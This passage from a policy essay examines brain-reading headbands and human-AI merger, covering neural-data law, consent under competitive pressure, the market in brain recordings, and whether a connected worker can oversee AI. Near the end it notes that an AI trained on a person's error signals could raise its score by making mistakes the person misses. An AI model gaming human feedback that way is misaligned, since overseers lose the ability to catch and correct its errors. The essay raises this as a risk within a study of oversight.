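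Other states did less in 2026. Illinois's SB 2994 would have barred employers from requesting, requiring or using neurotechnology data and let people sue for damages, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (March 2026). The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *IL SB2994* (2026). Vermont's H.814 passed, but it places no duties on employers. The rights it recognises include one to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology", which looks like a garbled version of Bublitz's liberty to change one's mind. A worker could cite it as a right to take the headband off, but could not enforce it.

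### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the person consents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban doesn't cover all emotion recognition, so a shop may be allowed to use the same software on its customers. *Recital 44* of the Act gives two reasons for the ban: the systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employers have power over the people they would be judging.

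The ban applies to inferences from biometric data. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* counts brain activity as biometric data and mentions headbands built into hard hats and caps. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines exclude physical states such as fatigue and pain, so a headband that only detects sleepiness falls outside the ban. But the guidelines extend the ban to inferring intentions, which the legal text doesn't mention.

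If the guidelines are right about intentions, the headband could be prohibited in Europe, because its whole function is to work out what the worker wants. The maker could answer that a command is not an inference about the worker, any more than a mouse click is. That seems right for "delete the draft", but it is less convincing when the band detects that a paragraph annoys the worker and has an agent rewrite it. The system has then inferred an emotion at work from brain signals, and the article has no exception for inferences that help the worker. A court might still decide that the legislators were worried about employers judging their staff, not about a worker's own tools.

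California's ban on neural data depends on where the data comes from, while the EU's depends on what the system infers. A band that decoded only deliberate commands could therefore be legal in a Berlin office but illegal in a San Francisco one.

### Bonuses

An employer can turn extra pay for wearing the band into a penalty for refusing, even if workers who refuse still get ordinary pay, by letting that ordinary pay lose value. Suppose it pays 100, plus a bonus of 10 for wearing the band, and then freezes both while prices rise by 3% a year. After three years, 110 buys what 100.7 bought at the start, and 100 buys what 91.5 did. Workers now need the bonus just to match the original value of ordinary pay, and those who refuse the band have taken a real pay cut of 8.5%.

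Nobody threatened anyone, but if the workers had a fair claim to pay that kept up with prices, the bonus has become a penalty for refusing. California's ban avoids this problem because a worker's agreement, paid or unpaid, doesn't make collecting neural data lawful.

### When nobody gives an order

California's law restricts employers, so it probably wouldn't apply to a worker who bought a headband privately and used it at the office, or protect colleagues who then felt they had to buy one too.

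Suppose two such colleagues, Ana and Ben, compete for the same promotions. Each loses 2 by using an interface, counting money, discomfort and lost privacy. If only one connects, that person gains an edge worth 3 and the other loses 3. If both connect, the edges cancel out. The table gives Ana's result and then Ben's. It first covers an interface that provides only this edge, then one that also makes each user 3 better off whether or not the other connects.

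| Who connects | Edge only | Edge plus absolute gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Ana | 1, −3 | 4, −3 |
| Both | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |

When the interface provides only an edge, Ana is always better off by 1 if she connects. She gets 1 instead of 0 if Ben refuses, and −2 instead of −3 if he connects. Ben can reason the same way, so both connect and each ends at −2, although each would have had 0 if neither had connected. With the absolute gain, both still connect, but each ends at +1.

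More generally, let the cost be *c*, the edge *r* and the absolute gain *a*. Connecting changes a person's own result by *a* + *r* − *c*, whatever the other person does, and if both connect, each ends at *a* − *c*. People will therefore connect to their joint loss whenever

*a* < *c* < *a* + *r*.

With a cost of 2 and an edge of 3, universal adoption leaves both better off only if the absolute gain, *a*, exceeds 2. Someone who expects interfaces to enrich everybody and someone who expects a wasteful race can therefore agree completely about how people will behave while disagreeing about the size of *a*.

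The economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional when their value depends on having more of them than other people do. In an exam, nobody's rank improves if every candidate wears a headband. Most of the benefit to armies is also positional. In ordinary work, a faster worker also produces more for customers, but *a* includes only the share of this that reaches the worker. If headbands let a team make 29% more requests and the company then expects 29% more work for the same pay, the workers bear the burden and get no absolute gain.

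If Ana and Ben both obey a ban, each ends up at 0. That leaves each of them 2 better off than if both connected when the interface provides only an edge, and 1 worse off when it also provides the absolute gain. When the benefit is mostly positional, Ana's free choice to connect takes away Ben's good option, and an exception for volunteers would restart the competition. This is a better defence of California's refusal to accept consent than the idea that workers don't know what is good for them.

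Some people can also lose even when the average result is good. Suppose the absolute gain is 3, but Ben has a religious objection to the device, so connecting also brings him a loss of 5. He still connects, because connecting leaves him at −2 and refusing would leave him at −3. Ana ends at +1, and Ben is worse off than if nobody had invented the device.

### Connecting so as not to be left behind

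Musk and Altman could reply that they are comparing people with machines, not with each other. An edge over AI wouldn't cancel out when Ben connected too, so it would count as part of the absolute gain. But that edge shrinks as AI improves, while the edge over unconnected people does not. Suppose the cost of 2 recurs every year and AI progress halves the absolute gain of 3 every year. The gain falls below the cost after about seven months. Both Ana and Ben would stay connected after that, because whoever disconnected would still lose 3 to the other.

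The merger strategy needs wide adoption, which its advocates encourage by telling people they will fall behind if they decline. Consent given on that basis is problematic whether or not the claim is true.

The forecast that people who refuse brain implants will fall behind may well be false. Today's brain-reading headbands are slower than a keyboard, and if people are limited mainly by how fast they think, those who refuse even a good implant would lose little. Someone who had an operation because of an exaggerated forecast would have chosen freely but on bad information. The forecast could also come true because enough people believed it and connected their brains to AI.

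If the claim is true, the person is well informed but has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer would say this is still not coercion if nobody has wronged them, and that their consent is as valid as the appendicitis patient's. International texts use a looser standard. UNESCO's Recommendation covers implicit as well as explicit coercion, and the Human Rights Council wants consent to be "real". Andrew (2025) goes further in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, arguing that involuntary use of neurotechnology as a condition of employment or social participation could violate freedom of conscience. If a court accepted this, it would still have to decide who must do what, because in a market no single person has imposed the condition.

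The comparison with surgery also assumes that the surgeon didn't cause the illness. Musk and Altman both helped found interface companies, and both helped build the AI that, on their own account, makes interfaces necessary, so their prediction is not quite the innocent warning Nozick had in mind. In a 1981 article on wage offers, the philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the people making it also keep others from having a better feasible alternative. A world with slower AI might be such an alternative.

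Whether this is fair to Altman depends on whether AI development could ever have been slowed. If he was right in 2017 that nobody could stop the process, he was only describing what was coming. OpenAI's recent proposal for a ceiling on AI capabilities suggests that its leaders now think limits are possible. Asking for limits counts in their favour, because a company that opposed them, raced ahead and sold people the remedy would have a much weaker defence against the charge of coercion.

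### Literacy and phones

People already live with technologies they can't easily refuse. An adult who can't read will struggle to find work almost anywhere, and in many cities it is hard to use a bank or park a car without a phone. Few people call this coercion, and most are glad that they can read and have a phone. An advocate of merger can reasonably ask why brain interfaces should be different.

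Literacy is the more favourable precedent because it has enormous benefits, such as being able to read a medicine label, no matter how many other people can read. States also cover most of the cost by running schools. If interfaces were as beneficial, Ana and Ben would have little reason to complain.

The comparison with literacy and phones holds for a headband, which also requires no surgery, but not for an implant. A person who tires of a phone can put it away, but may need a second operation to remove an implant.

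A bigger difference is how much implant users would depend on particular companies. No company can take away a person's ability to read, or change how it works overnight. Phone users depend on companies, but they can switch to another brand and keep their number. A person whose memory and planning relied on one firm's implant and one firm's model would find switching much harder, even with a legal right to disconnect.

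A printed book also reveals nothing about its reader. Phones reveal a lot, including where their owners sleep and whom they call, and many people put up with this because they need the phone. That makes phones a poor argument for accepting more disclosure on the same terms, especially from a device that picks up reactions its wearer never chose to express. The comparison with literacy and phones is strongest for a removable band that works with any company's agents and keeps its recordings on the worker's own computer, and weakest for a two-way implant from a single supplier, which is much closer to what merger requires.

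Most countries also still provide alternatives, such as paper forms and counter staff, for people who can't read well or don't own a phone. People who refused brain interfaces would need similar alternatives in hospitals, tax offices and job centres. But these services cost more per person as fewer people use them, so the pressure to close them would grow as refusing became harder.

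## The market in neural data

If brain interfaces became as hard to refuse as phones, their users would produce far more brain recordings than laboratories ever have. Companies that build decoders want those recordings because merging people with AI would require much better decoders than exist today. The terms on which companies collect the recordings would partly determine who gains from a merger.

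### Why decoders need so much data

A decoder for merging humans with AI would have to recognise almost anything a person might want to tell the AI, from noisy signals that differ between people, while a decoder that moves a cursor only has to tell a few intentions apart. Conduit, the start-up behind the headband scenes, records people doing something it can check, such as writing text, and trains its models to predict text with a similar meaning from the brain activity. Bashkansky cites the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that scale usually beats clever hand-designed methods, and concludes that Conduit must collect orders of magnitude more data than academic researchers ever have.

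Conduit scores its predictions by cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Bashkansky reports that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data, or

s = a + b log₁₀H,

where *s* is the score, *H* is the number of hours, and *a* and *b* are constants. The table uses invented values, with a score of 0.3 at 10,000 hours and *b* equal to 0.1. It assumes that each person records for 1,000 hours a year and that volunteers cost $30 an hour.

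| Hours recorded | Score | People recording for a year | Cost of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 | $300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 100 | $3 million |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 1,000 | $30 million |
| 10 million | 0.6 | 10,000 | $300 million |

Each gain of 0.1 takes ten times as much data as the company had before. If *b* were half as large, each gain would take a hundred times as much. Real values would change the multiple, but each further gain of the same size would still take more data than the last.

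The trend is plausible. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) cites academic models whose accuracy also kept rising with more hours of recordings. The line can't continue forever, since the score can't exceed 1, and noise will probably flatten it sooner. A good score also doesn't prove that the band can convey an unspoken wish, because Conduit can calculate the score only when it knows the right answer.

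At the scale in the last row of the table, a company would do better to sell headbands than to hire volunteers. Ten thousand customers could supply ten million hours of recordings in a year, and they would pay for the headbands. Their recordings would be less useful in one respect, because the customers would not be doing assigned tasks, but the company could learn what they had meant from every correction they made to a decoded message.

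The recordings could also help companies develop brain stimulation. In her 2030 scene, Bashkansky expects that a company already able to read brains will need far less data to learn to write to them. A worker who let a band read commands might therefore help develop a device that changes what people think.

### One model for many purposes

Until recently, a company that wanted to detect epileptic seizures needed recordings in which experts had labelled every seizure, and those recordings were of little use for anything else. Brain foundation models can learn from unlabelled recordings. Developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the model to fill them in from what comes before and after. After many thousands of these exercises, the model has learned how brain signals usually behave, and developers can adapt it to a particular task with a few labelled examples.

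Hanley and colleagues compare a conventional epilepsy detector, which might use about 80 hours of EEG, with BrainWave, a foundation model trained on more than 40,000 hours. BrainWave needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. After developers used data from a Czech hospital to adapt it to detect seizures, it worked at the Mayo Clinic in the United States without further training. Such models might also cut the time needed to fit a decoder to a new user from many hours to minutes, which would matter a great deal to companies that sell EEG headbands.

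Developers combine brain recordings from whatever sources they can get, because there is no equivalent of the public internet for this kind of data. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia published EEG recordings from more than 14,000 patients for researchers, and these are now a standard part of training data. Emotiv, the company that Guido Girardi took to court in Chile, trained a foundation model on them together with its proprietary data. Some of the recordings date from the early 2000s, when nobody could have asked the patients about this use.

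A fault in a general model also affects more products than a fault in a specialised one. Hanley and colleagues cite an EEG test for Parkinson's disease that was 81% accurate for men and 64% for women. If a foundation model were trained mostly on men's data, every product built on it might be less accurate for women. A headband, for example, might misread women's commands more often than men's.

### Who collects and who buys

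By 2024 there were 153 consumer neurotechnology companies, up from 41 ten years earlier and more than the number of medical ones, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril*. Hospitals, universities and implant companies also hold large collections of neural data. In February 2026 NextSense began selling wireless earbuds that record EEG and play sounds to deepen sleep. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees such products as the start of commercial-scale sales.

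There is less evidence of an open trade in the recordings. Most companies seem to collect them for their own products. They share the recordings with firms that store or analyse data and sometimes with academic researchers. Hanley and colleagues expect a real market to develop as companies look for steady income. They point to early "Brain-Data-as-a-Service" businesses, which standardise recordings and license them to model developers.

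*Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), a Neurorights Foundation report, gives the fullest account of the terms. Genser, Damianos and Yuste looked for every company that sold consumers a device that records neural data, excluding medical devices, products for businesses and devices that only stimulate, and found 30. They collected the companies' privacy policies and user agreements and had two researchers code each document separately. They also wrote to each company up to three times, and 11 replied.

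| Question | Yes | No | Silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company share personal data with third parties? | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Does it sell data? | 2 (implied) | 4 | 24 |
| Can users withdraw consent? | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Can users have data deleted? | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The report's best-known figures are worse than these, because it counts silence as permission: 29 of the 30 companies can share data, and over 85% can apparently sell it. This is a reasonable warning to customers, since a company that has made no promise about sharing or selling data breaks none by doing so, but it isn't evidence that 26 companies were selling data. The report's authors belong to or advise an advocacy group, and they acknowledge that they examined the companies' documents, not their conduct. They also concluded that 29 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits.

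Only 13 companies mentioned neural data in their policies. Emotiv said that EEG was not personal information because it could not identify anyone by itself, while Healium said that it could. Many promises covered only personal information, so if a company didn't classify EEG as personal, none of its safeguards might apply to the recordings. OpenBCI, for example, reserved the right to disclose information that didn't identify users "without restriction".

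Later evidence is more limited but consistent with these findings. In 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no major provider whose terms explicitly barred using a device's output in decisions about employment, insurance or medical care. An employer could therefore request a worker's focus scores without asking the device's maker to break its own terms.

### Where training conflicts with data protection

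The purpose limits in data protection law are hard to apply to a foundation model, because its developers don't yet know what people will do with it. Hanley and colleagues imagine a patient who agrees to let their neural recordings be used in future research. A laboratory trains a diagnostic model on the recordings and publishes it, and a surveillance firm adapts the model to track employees' stress. The patient might have welcomed the diagnostic model and hated the stress tracking, but consented to "research" before either existed.

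When datasets come with different conditions, Hanley and colleagues suggest that developers follow the strictest for now. A single archive that excluded commercial use would then make any model trained on it non-commercial. Companies would probably leave that archive out, which would respect the patients' wishes but leave the model with less data about their illness.

Withdrawing consent causes a different problem because the model has already been trained on the data. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops future processing but doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A company could delete the worker's recordings and keep the model, arguing that it contains only general patterns. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so that argument won't always succeed. In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies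 that obtained data deceptively to delete the models built from it as well. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models built from its users' pictures.

In the invented example, the scaling formula gives a drop in score of only about 0.00004 when one worker's 1,000 hours are removed from a dataset of a million, so nearly all the cost of a withdrawal comes from retraining the model. As a compromise, a law could let the company wait until its next scheduled training run, within a fixed limit such as a year, and then require it to leave out everyone who had withdrawn. Training ten separate models on ten groups of users would make each withdrawal cheaper, since the company would retrain only one of them. But each model would have a tenth of the data and, in the example, score 0.1 lower on its own.

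Deletion becomes harder once a company has shared its data. In Bashkansky's 2030 scene, the headband sends embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode brain activity, directly to AI companies. Even if the worker persuaded the headband maker to erase its copies, an AI company might still have the embeddings in its logs, an agent's memory or its training data. The GDPR requires a company to tell recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Where the GDPR doesn't apply, the worker may have to find each recipient. Bía, one of the surveyed companies, said that it could not delete data held by third parties such as Amazon and Shopify. That data was probably not neural, but a headband maker whose neural data was held by third parties could give the same answer.

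Many companies avoid these duties by removing names and calling the recordings anonymous. One surveyed company, IDUN Technologies, said it would store anonymised data "for a long time". Most privacy law doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but a brain recording can identify a person, much like a fingerprint. Someone who has one named recording of a person may be able to find that person's other recordings in an archive with the names removed.

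A trained model might also reveal whose data it was trained on. Models often make smaller errors on data they have seen before, so a company could feed in a customer's recording and treat an unusually small error as a sign that the customer was in the training data. If the model had been trained on an epilepsy archive, the company might infer that the customer had epilepsy. Researchers have carried out such membership inference attacks on models of brain scans and on EEG classifiers, but according to Hanley and colleagues, no one has yet done so on brain foundation models.

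The attack could do harm even if it was inaccurate. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are in the epilepsy archive, and the attack flags 90% of those 100 but also 10% of everyone else. It would flag 90 patients and 9,990 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be in the archive, but an insurer that bought the list might charge everyone on it more.

### Proposals in the United States and the OECD

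In April 2025 three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, cited the Neurorights Foundation's survey in asking the FTC to investigate. They wanted the agency to make companies report how they handle neural data and to start writing rules to limit secondary uses such as AI training. That September they introduced the MIND Act, which calls for an FTC study but would not itself ban sales of neural data.

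Neither effort has led to a federal rule on neural data. Davis Wright Tremaine doubted that the bill would advance in an election year, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. The FTC's power over deceptive practices is limited here because the FTC Act doesn't require companies to publish a privacy policy or let people delete their data, and a company that promises little is hard to accuse of deception. The FTC also has a rule on breaches of health data, which Antonopoulos thinks is likely to cover neural data, but the agency can't regulate medical devices directly.

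A New York bill, S9008, would bring neural data under the state's rules for data brokers and require consent and disclosure before anyone sold or shared it, according to a March 2026 description by Morrison Foerster. Broker laws in California and Vermont cover businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. If New York used a similar definition, the rules would apply to a middleman but perhaps not to a headband maker selling its own customers' recordings. A maker could also keep the recordings and sell access to a model trained on them.

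The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, writes that the paper drew on information from 16 companies in six countries. The companies sorted their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, inferences such as a person's emotions, and ancillary data such as device records. Because companies collect and earn money from data in different ways, the OECD's analysts doubt that one set of rules would suit them all. They want governments to clarify how the law classifies neurodata and which company is responsible for it at each stage, and to support common standards and secure ways of sharing it.

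Jared Genser, who co-wrote the Neurorights Foundation's survey, noticed that the companies in the paper reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with data protection authorities. If that holds more widely, the officials responsible for the recordings hardly know these companies, which deal mainly with officials who check whether the devices are safe. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance in early 2027.

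### Who should control the recordings

One proposal is to let people own their neural data and charge for it. Existing law gives this little support. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's supreme court held that a patient did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a profitable product. Legislators could create such a right, but under the scaling formula, most people would probably earn little from it. If each gain of 0.1 is worth $100 million to a company, a worker's 1,000 hours would add about $43,000 of value to a dataset of a million hours, but only about $43 to a dataset of a billion. Contributors could therefore bargain only early on, while their data was still scarce.

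Ownership also makes selling neural data normal. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* warns that employers and insurers could come to expect the data as part of a job or policy. An inalienable right, one that people can't sell or sign away, would prevent this. Most countries treat the right to vote this way. But an inalienable right would also stop a worker from selling harmless recordings for a good price, and it would still need a law to define it and somebody to enforce it.

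Fiduciary duties would let companies keep the data but require them to use it in the customer's interest, as a lawyer must with a client's secrets. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty for companies that hold people's data. These seem to suit the headband, since the worker depends on the judgement of the company that makes it and can't watch what the company does with the signals. The duties would apply regardless of the terms of service, so the worker would no longer have to study those terms.

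Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. Doctors and lawyers also earn money from the people they serve, so such a conflict doesn't always rule out loyalty, but it is worse for a company whose main income comes from selling data. The workplace headband adds another difficulty because the employer pays for it and the worker wears it, so a law would have to state that the maker owes its loyalty to the worker.

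A data trust could solve the bargaining problem that individual ownership can't. One person's recordings are worth little to a large company, but a trust could bargain on behalf of a hundred thousand people. Independent trustees would manage the recordings, decide who may use them and for what, and collect payment or other benefits for the group. Katharina Pistor, another legal scholar, combines this idea with ownership, arguing that the people who produce data should jointly own the combined dataset while companies act as their agents. Either arrangement would fail if the headband maker kept its own copy, and a trust holding so many recordings would be an attractive target for thieves.

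Processing recordings on the device avoids much of this because the company never receives them. According to the policy for BrainCo's FocusCalm headband, EEG data stayed in an app on the user's phone, and the app deleted it after each session. Genser and colleagues estimate that a typical consumer device may need only about one ten-thousandth of what it records, so most of the data that companies upload serves some other purpose or none. Regulators can also check what a device sends out more easily than what a company does with the data afterwards. Privacy can depend more on the product than on the company. An investor gave 50 of BrainCo's Focus 1 headbands to a Chinese primary school, which reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration, and the data went to the company's server and the teacher.

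Even if neural recordings stay on people's devices, somebody still has to train the decoder. Devices can learn locally and send back only adjustments to the shared model, but those adjustments can reveal something about the recordings. A large decoder may also be too big for a phone. The most sensible default is probably to process recordings on the device and let people who want to help improve the decoder donate theirs through a trust. Progress would be slower because fewer people would take part. If each gain takes ten times as much data as the last, fewer donors could delay a merger of humans with AI by years, so its advocates have a reason to oppose the arrangement.

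### Should selling neural data be illegal?

The first argument for a ban is that someone who sells a year of recordings can't know what decoders will extract from them in ten years, and can't get them back. People who need money would be the first to sell. Refusing would also become harder for everyone else, because once most customers accepted a discount in exchange for their recordings, the full price would look like a charge for privacy.

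One objection is that a broad ban could harm research. Hospitals often charge for data to recover the cost of preparing it, so under a ban scientists could lose access to recordings that help them study epilepsy or build better speech implants. This worry motivates the proposal in The Transmitter to regulate uses of neural data and leave basic researchers free to share it. A well-drafted ban could exempt approved research, though companies would then have a reason to describe product development as research.

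A ban might also protect the largest companies. A start-up that couldn't buy recordings would have to collect its own, while a firm with ten million headbands in use would already have all it needed. The ban wouldn't stop a buyer from acquiring a whole company, either. Twelve of the 30 surveyed policies said data might pass to a new owner in a merger or sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million.

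On balance, a narrow ban seems justified. It would cover raw recordings and scores about identifiable people, which can harm an individual most, and allow supervised transfers for research. Genser and colleagues would let a company's new owner receive neural data only from customers who agreed. Removing the other customers' data before a takeover would close the largest loophole. To avoid entrenching the biggest companies, the law would also need to let customers take their recordings to a competitor.

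### Who would gain power

Musk's hope that billions of merged people would share power over AI depends on who runs the decoders. A company with more users gets more recordings, which it can use to improve its decoder, and a better decoder attracts more users. *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy*, also from the Centre for Future Generations, predicts that early movers will capture talent and data and shape the industry's standards.

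The scaling formula gives some reason to doubt that one company would take the whole market. In the example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data scores only 0.1 lower, and the leader would need ten times its current data to double that lead. Foundation models that anyone can download would also help small companies. But a small difference in score may decide which headband people can tolerate using. Users would also hesitate to leave a decoder that had adapted to them over years, even for one that was better on average.

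Whoever ran the decoder could influence users' decisions in a way that phone makers cannot. When the signal is weak, the decoder's language model largely determines which message it sends. A company with a million users, each producing 50 ambiguous commands a day, could change 500,000 decisions a day by adjusting the language model so that 1% of those commands came out in favour of its own products. Individual users probably wouldn't notice, since every decoder makes mistakes. An owner with political aims could use the same method to influence what people read or whom they wrote to.

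Privacy law wouldn't prevent this, because the company could do it without keeping or selling any recordings. Competition rules might help more. Governments could require headbands to work with any company's agents, let independent testers check whether a decoder favours its owner, and stop a company from controlling both the decoder and the AI that receives its output. In Bashkansky's scenario, different companies own the decoder and the AI, which provides some protection, but by 2030 the AI companies have trained their models to accept Conduit's encoding. A competitor would have to persuade them to train their models on its own encoding or pay to use Conduit's.

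The European Group on Ethics comes closest to addressing this problem. In its September statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the group argues that neuro-AI infrastructure embodies political and economic choices. According to ERA Portal Austria's summary, its recommendations include building Europe's capacity to govern this infrastructure in the public interest. Europe could do so by funding a public decoder, so that people could connect to an AI without depending on a private company. But a government with its citizens' brain recordings could do more harm than a company with the same data, because it can also arrest people. A public decoder would therefore be safe only if the recordings never left the headband.

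## Whether a connected person can still oversee AI

Advocates of merger want people to stay in control of AI, and by late 2026 politicians and AI companies were debating how to ensure that. On 30 November, the day OpenAI proposed its ceiling on AI capabilities, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries that signed it would have to decide what counts as oversight, and whether someone whose brain is connected to an AI can provide it.

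### What oversight requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system with a stop button or similar means.

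Most of the worker's agents would fall outside these rules, because relabelling a plot isn't a high-risk use. An agent that ranked job candidates would probably be covered, since recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. But the duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

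Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a mismatch in Article 14. The company that provides the system must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the company that uses the system. The bias is also hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in their work on autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different. An image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow fails this condition even when its answers are right, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The second, tracing, requires at least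 one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this view, nobody has to approve each action. A commander who understands a weapon and limits where it operates may control it without deciding on every shot. An advocate of merger could say the same about a worker who makes coffee while AI agents keep working.

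Together, the two accounts suggest a five-question test for an overseer. Neither was written with merger in mind, so the test extends them and has no legal force.

1. **Understanding:** does the person know what the AI is doing and how it could go wrong?
2. **Independent judgement:** would the person reject a bad plan that the AI favoured?
3. **Time:** can the person reach that judgement before the action takes effect?
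4. **Power to stop:** does the AI halt when the person tells it to?
5. **Accountability:** does somebody know that they will have to answer for the result?

Neither account lists time separately, but a stop button is useless to someone who sees the problem after the e-mail has gone.

### The best case for a connected overseer

Bashkansky calls the 2035 scene "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future". In the same story, by 2030, working without a headband feels like talking to a "superpowered alien" that is eager to help but unsure what the person wants. The band can fix this without decoding thoughts perfectly. Bashkansky compares the band to a noisy GPS signal in a city, which can't locate a car by itself but works well with a map and a planned route.

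This argument is about tracking. If the band picks up reasons the worker wouldn't have bothered to type, more of the worker's intention reaches the AI, and the agents need less correction.

An EEG headband could also help the worker signal an objection. When people notice a mistake, even someone else's, their brains automatically produce a brief, distinctive wave called an error-related potential, which EEG can usually detect within half a second. Someone supervising factory robots might therefore be able to stop one without reaching for a button.

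In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used people's brain signals to correct a robot that had to pick one of two objects. A light showed the participant which object was right, and the robot began to move its arm towards one of them. If the decoder found an error signal in the participant's EEG, the robot switched to the other object. Twelve people took part, five of whom controlled the robot live. The researchers trained the decoder for the first live trials on only 50 examples. When the decoder misread someone and the robot chose wrongly, the person's brain produced another error signal, which was often much easier to detect.

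In the live sessions, the robot's first choice was right about 70% of the time. Suppose the decoder is right with probability *a*, whether or not the robot has made a mistake. The robot then ends up at the right object with probability

0.7*a* + 0.3*a* = *a*.

The decoder helps only if it is more accurate than the robot alone, and a decoder with 60% accuracy would make this robot worse.

Reported accuracies vary a lot. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, detected error signals in seven people with a balanced accuracy (the average of the decoder's accuracy on mistakes and on correct actions) of 91%. A simulated robot used the signals to learn what human gestures meant. But an online study of eight people, described in the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, reached only about 60%. The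 13 articles in another review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, all reported results from laboratories.

Weak signals are more useful for training an AI than for stopping a particular action, because errors can average out over many readings. If a decoder is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 readings is right about 98% of the time. In simulations by the researchers who ran the eight-person study, feedback with 60% accuracy shortened the first route to a target from 80 steps to 20.

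In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The arm earned less reward when a decoder judged from brain recordings that a person had seen an error. The decoder was mostly 70% to 90% accurate on recordings from 12 people. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm trained on carefully designed rewards and none for an arm that learned only from successes and collisions. The recordings came from an earlier experiment, so none of the 12 people had seen this arm. The result suggests that an AI can learn from a signal this noisy, but it doesn't show whether people watching the arm would have produced the right signal.

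*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the headband. Ten people wore EEG caps while they judged AI-generated images, and the best decoder correctly identified whether they were satisfied about 81% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator produced a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92%. Some of that gain may have come from having more attempts. The researchers also excluded trials in which people gave inconsistent ratings, so the 81% doesn't cover the hardest judgements. They want such systems to support deliberate human decisions rather than replace them.

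An error signal shows only that the person noticed something unexpected. A very capable agent will often surprise people by doing something right, and some of its worst mistakes may look ordinary. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the person notices all 10. A decoder with 90% accuracy flags 9 of those mistakes and 99 of the 990 correct actions, so only one flag in 12 marks a real mistake. A flag is therefore a better reason to pause and check the action than to reverse it automatically.

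The signal also comes after the mistake. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points this out and proposes training a model to predict the brain response from images of the road, then using the predictions to train a self-driving system. This removes the delay, but it also takes the person out of the process, because the car learns from predicted brain responses.

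Training an AI on a person's error signals creates another risk, because the AI can improve its score either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes the person doesn't notice. A headband that detects surprise would give the AI excellent information about which mistakes the person misses.

### Automation bias and the feeling of control

People who oversee machines often stop checking them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that fully reliable instruments contradicted, most students followed the advice.

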